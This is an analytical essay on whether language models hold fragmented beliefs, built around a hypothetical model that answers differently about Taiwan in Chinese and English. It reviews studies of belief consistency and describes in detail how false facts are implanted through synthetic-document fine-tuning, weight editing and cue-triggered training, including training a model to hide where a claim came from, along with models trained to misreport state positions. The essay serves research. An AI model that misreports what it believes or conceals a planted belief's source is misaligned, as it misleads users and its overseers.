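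But none of the domains was political, and the prompts were all in English. No government requires a particular answer about whether a patient has kidney disease or which player in a game is a werewolf. The result makes it less likely that models have fragmented beliefs on every topic, but leaves open whether they do on topics where a state has an official position. Three of the nine models, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 and GLM-5, come from Chinese developers, so researchers could apply the same method to questions about Taiwan.

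Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could also accept all of this and deny that the models believe anything. They claim that "belief" is a useful description for predicting what the best models do.

### Where answers do shift

Several other studies found much less stability, though they tested different things.

Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, tested whether models keep the same stance on a dispute whichever side a request favours. They used a language model to write 114,745 pairs of prompts from English Wikipedia sections on controversies. One pair asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and then why it believes that they are a necessary and even beneficial part of development. Another model compares the two replies and rates their agreement from −2 to 2. Two refusals count as full agreement, and a single refusal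 counts as 0. Gupta and colleagues convert the average rating to a score from 0 to 100, using (average + 2) × 100/4.

| Model | Consistency score | Pairs with at least one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 42.9 | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 19.5 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12.6 | 0.2% |
| GLM-4.5 Air, before assistant training | 7.4 | 0.3% |

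The rating model is stricter than human readers, giving replies written to agree completely a score of 81.5 where people gave 99. Refusals account for some of the consistency. About 30 of Haiku's 68.8 points come from pairs in which it refused at least once, though Sonnet 4 scores almost the same with far fewer refusals.

The scores show that a model's willingness to defend a claim on request is weak evidence that it believes the claim. The prompts attribute a view to the model and request an explanation of it, which the model could write without holding the view, as a barrister can argue either side. A low score therefore does not show that the model has contrary beliefs about sweatshops.

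R1 argued for almost any side of ordinary controversies, yet Naseh and colleagues found that it repeatedly gave Beijing's position on Taiwan. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model kept to the Chinese government's position on all four issues where the government had one, across four alternative ways of prompting. GPT-5, by contrast, agreed that demands for democracy drove the Arab Spring, then reversed itself after a brief counterargument. A model that is firm only where Chinese rules apply has probably had specific training on those subjects, though that training could have produced either a firm belief or only a habit of giving the same answer.

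Answers also change within a single conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after an activity that added text to the conversation. The models debated another model, went through ten rounds of persuasion by one, read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure, or researched a topic on the web. The researchers also gave the models practical tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a view. For instance, choosing a vegan restaurant implied support for veganism.

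After a debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%. Claude Sonnet 4's stated position shifted less often (24.9%), but its behaviour shifted about as often (40.0%). Grok 4 changed its stated position in 27.2% of cases after reading material on political topics, and its behaviour in 23.3%. Web research had smaller effects on stated positions, and changed GPT-5's in only 1.7% of cases. The high figures for debate partly reflect the choice of questions, since Geng and colleagues picked safety questions on which one model agreed to help and another refused.

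Removing the sentences most relevant to each political question from the reading material did not reliably shrink the shifts. The general slant of the text seems to matter more than the particular evidence in it, which counts somewhat against the view that these models were weighing reasons. Smolin and Wilder also found that instances which had reasoned differently about a case gave different probabilities. Both results differ somewhat from the change from English to Chinese, because an 80,000-word book contains arguments and the language of a question does not.

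In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. They used multiple-choice questions on which any first choice was correct, so that ability could not distort the result. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics helped. This qualifies Smolin and Wilder's finding that coherence rises with ability, since the two studies measure coherence differently.

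*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) challenges them most directly. The researchers asked seven models for probabilities on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. They then told the models the market's odds and asked them to bet. If a model gives an event a 35% chance and the market's odds imply 25%, the model should bet that the event will happen. Under one of the two payoff rules, the ideal stake is (0.35 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 13.3% of its money.

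No model bet in the direction of its own reported probability more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models often bet against it more than half the time. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin, so at least those three understood the task. Although the bets often didn't match the reported probabilities, each model mostly bet the same way under both payoff rules, with a correlation of around 85 to 90%.

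This seems to call for two rows in an access table, one for forecasting and one for betting. But the betting prompt included the market's probability and the forecasting prompt didn't, so some models may have changed their estimate before they bet. Pal and colleagues also used a stricter test than Smolin and Wilder. A model that bets only at unusually good odds would fail to match its reported probabilities, but a fitted α could account for its caution. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 models, while Smolin and Wilder's strongest model was GPT-5.6 Terra.

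*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) also reports smaller faults of this sort, using combinations of bets that profit from contradictions between a model's own forecasts. Such bets against GPT-OSS-120B earned at least 0.1% of the amount staked on 48 of 100 days of stock-market questions, but 1% or more on only six. Smolin and Wilder's method tolerates errors of this size because it treats each answer as a noisy sign of the belief.

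### Eight questions about Taiwan

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether Taiwan belongs to the PRC, using a yes-or-no question, a true-or-false statement, a sentence to complete and a multiple-choice question. She asks each in Chinese and in English. The model gives the PRC's official position in every Chinese answer and contradicts it in every English one. These invented answers exaggerate a real tendency. Ko describes research by Zhou and Zhang in which GPT models consistently gave more pro-China answers about US-China relations in Chinese than in English.

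The table shows how likely three hypotheses make the state position.

| Hypothesis | Four Chinese answers | Four English answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for all eight answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | Chance on every answer |
| One number for each language | 1 | 0 | All eight correct |
| One contrary belief, misreported in Chinese | 1 | 0 | All eight correct |

The single number is 0.5 because half the answers give the state position. It predicts each answer no better than a coin flip and gives the whole pattern a probability of 1 in 256. If the researcher hides one answer and estimates the number from the other seven, the prediction is even worse. With a Chinese answer hidden, three of the remaining seven give the state position, so the estimate is 3/7, about 0.43, which favors the wrong answer. The estimate also favors the wrong answer if she hides any of the others. With a separate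 number for each language, the three remaining Chinese answers correctly predict the fourth.

Trained misreporting predicts all eight answers as well as fragmented belief does, so the answers are not evidence for fragmented belief over misreporting. More questions of the same kind would not help decide between the two explanations.

Smolin and Wilder's own formula could also hide the split, because each question has its own α. Suppose the model's degree of belief that Taiwan belongs to the PRC is 0.05, every β is 1, and α is 0 for English questions and 8 for Chinese ones. The formula then gives the state position a probability of 0.05 in English and 0.99 in Chinese. A single belief can therefore fit the pattern almost perfectly, because the difference in α produces the difference between the languages.

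Constants like these could describe real differences between languages. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that, in tests across 14 languages, the language of the prompt often moved models by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass. But a model told to adopt a libertarian-left persona usually stayed closer to that region than to the authoritarian right in every language. The paper concludes that models probably apply one broadly shared map of ideologies, and that language shifts their position on it.

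To detect a split, the researcher would need many claims, including some on which the state position is "no", such as that the army fired on civilians in Beijing in 1989. A large α would wrongly predict "yes" for those claims in Chinese, so a single belief would no longer fit the answers. Adding a second number might fit them, but that number could represent what the model takes the Chinese government's position to be. The model could repeat that position in Chinese without believing it, so finding two numbers would not by itself show two beliefs.

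The researcher would also need neutral topics for comparison, because models can be inconsistent across languages even when no state has a position on the topic. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on Swiss referendum questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of votes, but Mistral's model did so on only 50.0%. Mistral's model voted yes on 17% of questions in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found that four models' answers about plain facts were also systematically unstable across languages. A gap on Taiwan is therefore informative only if it is much larger than the model's usual gap, as Ko found for Bolt.

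### Observations that could separate the explanations

More useful evidence would come from tasks that depend on the claim without asking for it. These include bets, forecasts and plans, as well as inferences drawn from the claim. The researcher can also show the model both of its answers, as Lewis's account suggests. The five explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Bets, forecasts and plans | Inferences from the claim | Both answers shown together |
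|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented belief | Fit the answer given in the same language | Follow that answer, even to unfamiliar conclusions | One answer or a third wins, and related answers change too |
| Trained misreporting | Agree across languages, against the state position | Ignore the state position outside familiar questions | The state position may return, while bets stay unchanged |
| No stable belief | Vary with the wording of the task | Vary with the wording | The latest answer or wording wins |
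| Different personas | Fit the character that the model is playing | Fit that character's views | Each answer belongs to a different speaker |
| A different question | Agree across languages about observable events | Each follows from its own meaning | The model explains both meanings |

The test works better with claims that have clear observable consequences. Whether Taiwan belongs to the PRC has little bearing on what anyone will observe, since a person who accepts Beijing's claim can still know that Taiwan's government collects taxes in Taipei. The model might therefore bet the same way about taxes in both languages even if its beliefs about sovereignty differed between them. The claim that the army did not fire on civilians in 1989 has clearer consequences. The researcher could ask how likely it is that a Beijing hospital's records from 4 June 1989 list many gunshot wounds, and offer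 bets at several odds. If the model believes the denial in Chinese, then in Chinese it should bet on the records listing many such wounds only at very long odds.

Planning tasks need the same care. Geng and colleagues' method, in which the model chooses tools and the researcher infers its view from the choice, would work here. A model could plan a museum exhibition on Beijing in 1989 and decide whether to look for relatives of people killed by the army. If it looked for them in English but not in Chinese, that would fit fragmented belief, but it could also be caution about a sensitive subject. The researcher could reduce this problem by telling the model that the exhibition is in Taipei and that its organisers want full coverage.

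Inferences are harder to learn by rote. Someone who believes that Taiwan belongs to the PRC should also accept consequences that rarely appear in official texts, such as that Taiwan's highest mountain, Yushan, is in the PRC. If Bolt accepted many such consequences in Simplified characters and rejected them in Traditional ones, a few memorised sentences would be a poor explanation of the difference. Researchers use similar tests on facts they have trained into models.

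A mismatch between a model's answers and its bets would be stronger evidence than a match. If a model gave the state position in Chinese but bet against it in the same language, a single fragment could not easily explain both. If its bets agreed with the state position, the effect of training might have spread from answers to bets, much as censorship spread between topics in Naseh and colleagues' fine-tuned model. The researcher should first measure how often answers and bets conflict on neutral subjects, since Pal and colleagues found conflicts at least 21% of the time on questions that involved no state.

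To test the persona explanation, the researcher could change the character while keeping the language, for example by asking the model in Simplified Chinese to answer as a Taiwanese engineer. A different answer would fit that explanation, but the model might also just be complying with the request.

Showing a model its own answers has a similar weakness. Pal and colleagues challenged models' earlier answers and checked whether they defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means they always did, GPT-4o averaged 0.84, but Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 0.04 when the researchers measured its confidence from token probabilities. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored −0.89, meaning it gave way more often when it had been more confident. For a model like that, the answer it keeps when challenged is not a good guide to which answer it believed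 more strongly.

Asking the model to judge its answers may work better. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects that Chinese developers train their models to censor. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they had at least some of the information. When the researchers asked a censored model to classify its own replies as true or false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model.

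Trained misreporting easily explains why a model would recognise its own false replies, since the model knows the truth and has learned to state something else. A defender of fragmented belief could answer that asking the model to check a reply is a different elicitation condition, which may bring a different fragment into use. The researcher could compare the two explanations by asking the model to classify its Chinese reply in both Chinese and English. A misreporting model should call the reply false in both languages, unless training has also taught it to defend the reply. A model whose beliefs are divided by language should call it true in Chinese and false in English.

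## False facts implanted by training, and how deeply a model holds them

Tests of belief are hard to check on a model like Bolt, because nobody knows in advance what it believes about Taiwan. Researchers can partly get around this by choosing a false claim, training a model on text that treats it as true, and seeing whether the model then acts as if it believes the claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims and measured belief depth, which is how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training.

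They sorted the claims into four groups by how much the model already knew that counted against them.

| Group | Example of a false claim | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Some news reports |
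| Subtle falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |

### Three ways to implant a claim

The simplest way to implant a false fact is prompting. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and kept the one that worked best.

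Another way to implant a false fact is to edit the weights directly. The researchers used AlphaEdit, which treats part of the weights as a store that links subjects to facts about them. For example, it can change the weights so that the internal state the model reaches on reading "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. This suits short associations, but to implant a whole story the researchers had to break it into single sentences, and the edits often failed to produce a coherent picture.

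Synthetic document fine-tuning is closer to ordinary learning. The researchers start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. For the inverse-cube law, this description has to specify details such as whether the Earth's year changes length. A language model then proposes documents that would exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and writes and revises them. This yields 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs around $80 per claim. The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tune the target model to predict all of this text, much as in its original training. The target model was Llama 3.3 70B in most of the experiments.

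Documents that attributed the claims to famous institutions worked about as well as documents that named no institution. Even a notice at the top of every document saying that someone had inserted it to make the model believe something false weakened belief only in the egregious claims. The variety of the documents mattered more. Models trained on paraphrases of a single text answered direct questions just as well but were worse at applying the claim elsewhere. If ordinary training works in a similar way, a model could absorb a state position because many kinds of text repeat it, whoever wrote them. That would fit Ko's count of Beijing's terms in Simplified Chinese web pages.

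The method is also used outside experiments. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on synthetic documents that reflect the principles it wants the model to follow. A developer could implant a government's position in the same way. The model might then assert that position sincerely, but that would not settle whether it was being honest.

### Using the claim in other tasks

Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F will say so and also set the oven that high. Slocum and colleagues gave models practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about consequences of the claim, such as safety rules for bakery kitchens, and requested rough estimates that depend on it less directly, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

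Fine-tuned and prompted models used the false claims widely, though they used egregious ones less in practical tasks. Edited models mostly did not use them. One claim was that traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a master's course in finance should include more psychology, the fine-tuned and prompted models said yes and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering the effect. The edited model weighed the two options without mentioning the effect.

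The prompted model's success shows a limit of this measure, because that model was following instructions, and prompted models often gave up their claims when challenged. So a planning task about Taiwan would not be enough to show that a model believes the state position, since the model could complete it by going along with what it thinks the user or operator wants.

### Surviving a challenge

Slocum and colleagues challenged the claims in three main ways. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer according to what it actually believed. They showed it a passage that assumed the claim and asked what was false in it. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

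One of the implanted claims is political. In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution. In the false version, the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning about its training, the fine-tuned model still answered that the amendment had passed by the invented margin. The prompted model correctly answered that it had failed. When asked to find the error in a passage containing the claim, the fine-tuned model gave a confused objection about when an abortion ban took effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

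Across the 24 claims, beliefs implanted by fine-tuning mostly survived these challenges, except for some of the egregious ones, while those implanted by prompting or editing did not. Extra reasoning made little difference. When the researchers encouraged a version of Qwen3 32B with implanted claims to reason for up to 1,200 tokens, it changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases.

Contrary evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the fine-tuned models often dropped the false claim. But an unmodified model often adopted the false claim when its search returned a detailed account of it, despite its knowledge of the truth. Dropping a claim after a search is therefore weak evidence that the belief was shallow, since models give up genuine knowledge this way too.

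A better test for pretence is to ask questions where a false answer would cause real harm. The researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it did so convincingly under ordinary questioning. Under the harder test, it stuck to the claim much less often than the fine-tuned model did, at least for subtle falsehoods and earlier events.

### Likeness to true knowledge inside the model

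A model could also learn to defend a claim without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues examined its internal states. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A truth probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and classifies the text as true if the total is above a threshold. They trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated matters, such as whether a named company is an airline, then applied it to both versions of each implanted claim. A claim passed if the probe classified the false version as true and the real version as false.

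Both prompting and fine-tuning reversed the probe's classifications for most claims outside the egregious group. The prompted models later abandoned many of these claims, so a "true" classification from this probe does not reliably indicate a lasting belief. It may partly reflect what the model is treating as true at the time.

The researchers therefore tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics on which they did no training. They then trained a new probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate false statements from true ones, and tested it on the remaining topic. This probe should find any general sign of falsehood in the activations that a weighted sum can detect. It caught most of the false claims, but missed all of the fine-tuned claims about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier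 events.

The model may still believe a claim that the strict probe catches. The probe partly picked up how normal or surprising a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. People may similarly store a strange fact differently from a dull one and believe both.

### One claim through all three measures

Doubling the distance between two bodies divides the gravitational force by four under Newton's law, but by eight under the implanted inverse-cube law. With an inverse-cube law, a planet nudged slightly off a circular orbit would either spiral into its star or drift away, so we should find few planets.

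The fine-tuned model used the inverse-cube law when it solved physics problems, and the claim also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. It did fairly well on use, though egregious claims as a group did worse in practical tasks. It did badly under challenge, because when the researchers asked it what was false in a passage that stated the law, it correctly picked out the law. Slocum and colleagues report results on the internal measure by group and not for this claim alone. Egregious claims generally resembled true knowledge less on the ordinary probe, and the strict probe detected them.

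An access table for this model would list the inverse-cube law under "solving a physics problem" and the inverse-square law under "checking a passage for errors". Passing in one elicitation condition and failing in another indicates fragmentation, and this is one of the clearest examples in a language model.

But there is a simpler explanation. Suppose the model is 70% confident in the inverse-cube law, and the passage also contains four other claims, each of which it thinks is 99% likely to be true. Someone then tells it that exactly one of the five is false. Treating the claims as independent, the odds that the false one is the gravity law are 0.30 × 0.99 to 0.70 × 4 × 0.01, or 0.297 to 0.028. The model should therefore be about 91% sure that the law is the error. A model with a single degree of belief could use the law in a physics problem and then reject it in the passage, because the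 request to find an error is itself evidence that there is one. (Smolin and Wilder's sixteen questions about each case avoided this problem, since none of them implied anything about the answer.)

A model's failure to express a belief in a second context points to fragmentation only if the change of context brings no new evidence about the claim. Switching from Simplified to Traditional characters comes much closer to meeting this condition than adding a warning that something is false.

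### Claims that depend on a cue

A claim implanted in one language usually spreads to others. Slocum and colleagues trained their models only on English documents, then translated the direct questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The models gave the false answer as often as they had in English. If training in one language created a fragment confined to that language, they should have given it less often in the others. But the training included no new Korean documents that denied the claim, whereas a model like Bolt probably learned about Taiwan from two bodies of text that describe it in opposing terms.

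In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models to accept claims only when a cue is present. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false claims, placing a tag that stated the claim before each document. They then put a new false claim in the tag and questioned the model. They counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the claim and the model never mentioned the tag, even in its reasoning.

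On simple questions about new claims, the belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Training on the documents alone also made the model accept false claims when the tag was absent. The researchers therefore added ordinary conversations to the training data and chose a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that kept belief without the tag at its original level.

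The resulting model did well on some of the measures of depth and poorly on others:

- On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, it used most kinds of claim nearly as often as a model fine-tuned on that single claim. It did less well in practical tasks, where it more often cited the tag.
- Under challenge, it was weaker. It gave up the claim more often when a user twice insisted that it was wrong.
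- Inside, it showed little sign of disbelief. The researchers used a method called the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". The original model produced many of these for a false claim in the tag. The trained model produced about as few as it did for true claims.

Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag raised the belief rate. But Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this may teach a model to hide where a claim came from without strengthening its belief in the claim. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, acted on about 90% of the claims, but its rate of doing so without citing the tag was at most 20%, which looks more like following an instruction than believing the claims.

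The tag also differs from a language or script in that it contains the claim. The model could have learned a general habit of treating whatever is in the tag as true, without storing anything about a particular claim. For Bolt, the claim about Taiwan would have to be in the weights already, and a cue unrelated to Taiwan would have to trigger it.

A limited search found no 2026 study that trained a model to hold a false claim only under a neutral cue of this sort. The experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could invent a claim about a fictional town, write thousands of documents that assert it in Simplified characters and thousands that deny it in Traditional characters, and fine-tune a model on both. If the claim passed all three measures in Simplified characters and failed them in Traditional, the result would show that ordinary training on divided text can create something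 very like a fragment.

### What the measures would show about Taiwan

The same search found no study that applied the three measures to a state position. The closest work on politics is *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, which reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations shifted a model's political answers and affected its behaviour in a practical task. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical treatment changed the model's attitude only on questions directly about those subjects. It may therefore be harder to implant opinions than facts through documents. Slocum and colleagues also warn that they tested only isolated factual claims.

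Suppose the state position is the factual claim that Taiwan is under PRC jurisdiction. A researcher would first test how a model uses the claim, for example by asking it to write code that tells airline passengers which government's entry rules apply in Taipei, or to estimate how much tax the PRC collects from makers of advanced chips, many of which are in Taiwan. She could then challenge the claim by describing a traveller who has lost her passport in Taipei and will miss urgent medical treatment if she goes to the wrong authority. Finally, she could apply a truth probe trained on statements unrelated to politics. She would run every test in both simplified and traditional Chinese.

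| Measure | Sincerely held position | Recited position | Position held only in Simplified characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks | High in both scripts | Low in both, except where a task resembles a familiar question | High in Simplified, low in Traditional |
| Survival under challenge | High in both | High for stock questions, low when a false answer does harm | High in Simplified, low in Traditional |
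| Likeness to true knowledge | High in both | Low in both | High in Simplified, low in Traditional |

A position that a model only recites is the hardest to predict. A developer can train a model to repeat a sentence however hard the user argues, so the debate test would reveal little about whether the model believes it. The lost passport case is more useful because a model that was only reciting the sentence would have a reason to stop.

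Two results suggest that training can make a model repeat a claim without believing it. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations whose system prompt told it to pretend that a claim was true. The model stopped asserting the claim once they removed the prompt. The amount of training may also matter. Their models usually began to accept a claim only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while Naseh and colleagues needed just 30 examples to make a small model censor most of its answers about Taiwan. This comparison is only rough because the two experiments used different models and different kinds of text.

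The scores for a sincerely held position are also uncertain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers cannot assume a model believes a claim they have implanted, since it may be playing a role or may hold the claim only in some contexts. In the paper's view, how much a belief varies with context depends mostly on its content, not on how the model acquired it. A model might then hold the same belief about baking in every language but change its belief about Taiwan with the script, even if it had learned both in the same way.

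The probe could also indicate a split in belief that isn't there. Slocum and colleagues found that their ordinary probe was less reliable on conversational statements than on multiple-choice answers, and it often classified false claims as true even in the unmodified model. A probe trained mostly on Simplified Chinese text might make more mistakes on Traditional Chinese text. The probe's results, like the model's answers, should therefore be compared with results on neutral topics.

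## Whose belief it is: the model, the conversation or the persona

Fragmented belief can explain why Bolt gives contrary answers about Taiwan in simplified and traditional Chinese only if one believer gave both answers. A user who gets those answers is like a customer who rings a shop twice and hears first that it closes at five, then that it closes at seven. The woman who answered has contradicted herself if she took both calls, but if her brother took one of them, the two disagree and neither need be confused.

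The individuation problem is the task of deciding which processes and outputs belong to one mind. Beckmann and Butlin note that it arises even for someone who treats a model's beliefs as a useful fiction, since she must still decide which answers to explain with the same set of beliefs. David Chalmers also sets aside whether the beliefs are genuine. His abstract for the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the things we talk to as "quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". A quasi-belief works like a belief in predicting behaviour, whether or not it is one. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks philosophers will eventually have to determine whether quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs. But quasi-beliefs can conflict too, so the question of who has them arises in either case.

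### The weights

If beliefs are lasting, the weights are the natural candidate for what holds them, because they are the only part of Bolt that persists between conversations. They contain whatever Bolt learned about Taiwan, and they produced both of its answers.

Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate for three reasons, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise. A model, meaning a design and a set of weights, is an abstract object that could exist without any computer running it. It stays the same during a conversation, although whatever we are talking to seems to learn things. And it behaves so differently from one conversation to the next that no coherent description fits it. Goldstein and Lederman, who are interpretationists, agree that attributing one set of beliefs and desires to a model does not predict its behaviour well.

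A defender of fragments can answer the objection that a model is abstract by counting weights as a believer only when a computer is running them. She can answer the objection that a model is incoherent by pointing out that fragmented belief is a theory of subjects whose behaviour can't be predicted from any single coherent set of beliefs. Egan used the same kind of observation to argue that Lewis had several maps of Princeton.

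This reply may attribute too many beliefs to the model, however. With a suitable prompt, the same weights will write as a flat-earther or an astrologer. If each of these counts as a fragment, the weights believe almost everything. The defender therefore needs a reason to treat Bolt's answers about Taiwan differently from views it voices on request. One reason is that nobody asked Bolt to take on a view, and only the script of the question changed.

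Identifying the believer with a particular computer instead of the abstract weights does not help, because several machines may share one conversation. A single chip also handles many conversations at once, so it could be producing the state position for one user in Chinese and a contradictory answer for another in English. Congdon writes that the question of physical location "ultimately reaches a dead end". The partner in a conversation is more like an online shopping cart, which stays the same cart throughout a visit, whichever machines keep track of it.

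### The instance, and the doubt that anyone is there

An instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, is the same kind of thing as the shopping cart. Goldstein and Lederman attribute beliefs and desires to instances because this gives workable and often accurate predictions. They propose that an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and has whatever other goals its prompt specifies.

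This proposal implies that there are two believers in Bolt's case. The instance that affirms the PRC's claim in Simplified characters wants to be honest, so it presumably believes the claim, and for the same reason the instance that denies the claim in English presumably believes the denial. They disagree, as the shopkeeper and her brother might. The proposal would go wrong if training had taught Bolt to misreport in one of the languages, because the instance using that language would lack the desire for honesty that the interpretation relies on.

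The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even the instance lasts long enough to be a believer. A model produces each token in a separate forward pass, or run through its layers. Many philosophers, following Derek Parfit, think a person persists because memories, beliefs, desires and character carry over from one moment to the next. Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one forward pass to the next, which is far too little for a believer to persist. In his view, the lasting partner that users think they are talking to is an illusion. If he is right, no lasting believer is behind Bolt's answers in two conversations, or even behind two sentences in the same conversation.

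Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over from one token to the next. At each token, components called attention heads store a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which contains the information at that position. At a later token, the head compares a query with the stored keys and draws in the values whose keys match. Beckmann and Butlin count 8 heads in each of the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B, so with 100 earlier tokens, the next prediction has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to them, each carrying 128 numbers.

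Some of these links carry states that resemble intentions. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A representation of "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line, though a reader could not have known this from the transcript. Attention then carried the representation forward and steered each word towards the rhyme.

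Yet the transcript and the weights together still determine these states. When a conversation moves to a new server, the service usually rebuilds the stored keys and values by running the same model over the transcript again. Beckmann and Butlin accept this, and suggest that a single instance can survive the rebuilding because the new states are almost identical to the old ones. Their reply makes it hard to call the connection thin, but it gives less reason to think the connection includes anything beyond what Birch named, since running the same weights on the same text is enough to recreate it. According to *The Formula*, Birch has written a response that treats effort levels, which are settings for how much computation a model spends on an answer, as a problem for the view that the instance is the individual.

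### Threads of instances

A service may also change models mid-conversation, for example by passing a hard question from a standard model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers wants the conversation partner to persist through such a change, so he identifies it with a thread, a sequence of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the previous one.

Beckmann and Butlin object that a new model can't use the old model's keys and values. It has to read the transcript and build its own, and its plans may be different. If a second model took over after "His hunger", it might not plan to end the line with "rabbit" and might write "grew into a lifelong habit" instead. They conclude that such a conversation contains one mind after another. On Chalmers's view the thread persists through the switch, but all its mental states are replaced, which is a serious drawback.

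This could matter for political answers from DeepSeek's models, since V3 gave far fewer standard favourable replies than R1 in Naseh and colleagues' tests. If a service started a conversation with V3 and then passed it to R1, R1 might contradict what V3 had said about Taiwan. On the thread view, one believer would then have changed its mind or be divided. If each instance is a separate believer, R1 would have disagreed with V3, and we would need no fragments to explain the change.

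For two separate conversations with the same model, it makes no difference whether we treat the believer as a thread or an instance. Chalmers draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, according to the announcement of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*. In the series, office workers undergo surgery that separates their memories of work from their memories of life outside. The self at work may trust the company while the self at home, in the same body, despises it. If memory determines who the believer is, neither self holds contradictory beliefs, and Bolt's Chinese and English conversations likewise have separate believers.

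### What branching conversations show

Smolin and Wilder measured how closely instances of the same model agree in their degrees of belief. They used 30 cases in each of three domains (kidney disease, Werewolf and survey experiments) and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, they asked the model to reason in words about the uncertain fact, such as whether a certain player is a werewolf, and sampled five pieces of reasoning. They then asked for a probability in five separate continuations of each piece. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 probabilities for each model in each domain. All 25 instances for a case began with the same weights and the same information, and only chance made their reasoning differ.

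About half of the variance in the probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning an instance had started with. This share doesn't show how far apart two instances end up. It would be half whether the average probabilities after the five pieces of reasoning about one patient had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2, as long as the answers after any one piece scattered around their average by the same amount. Two instances might differ only slightly, giving 10% and 14%, for example.

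In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and asked the model all sixteen of their questions after each one. As in their main test, they predicted some of the answers from the others. Predictions were generally better, sometimes by a wide margin, when they were based on answers that followed the same piece of reasoning. Answers that followed a different piece still usually had some predictive power.

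The weights therefore account for part of what an instance believes. Someone who knows how one instance judged a patient can roughly predict another's judgement, and on this evidence a belief of the weights would be a tendency that their instances share. The remaining differences belong to the instance, because its own reasoning led it to a view that the weights and the case had not fixed. The earlier text also improved predictions of bets and decisions, as a belief should. This counts against the objection that an instance simply continues in the direction of that text, whether or not it believes anything.

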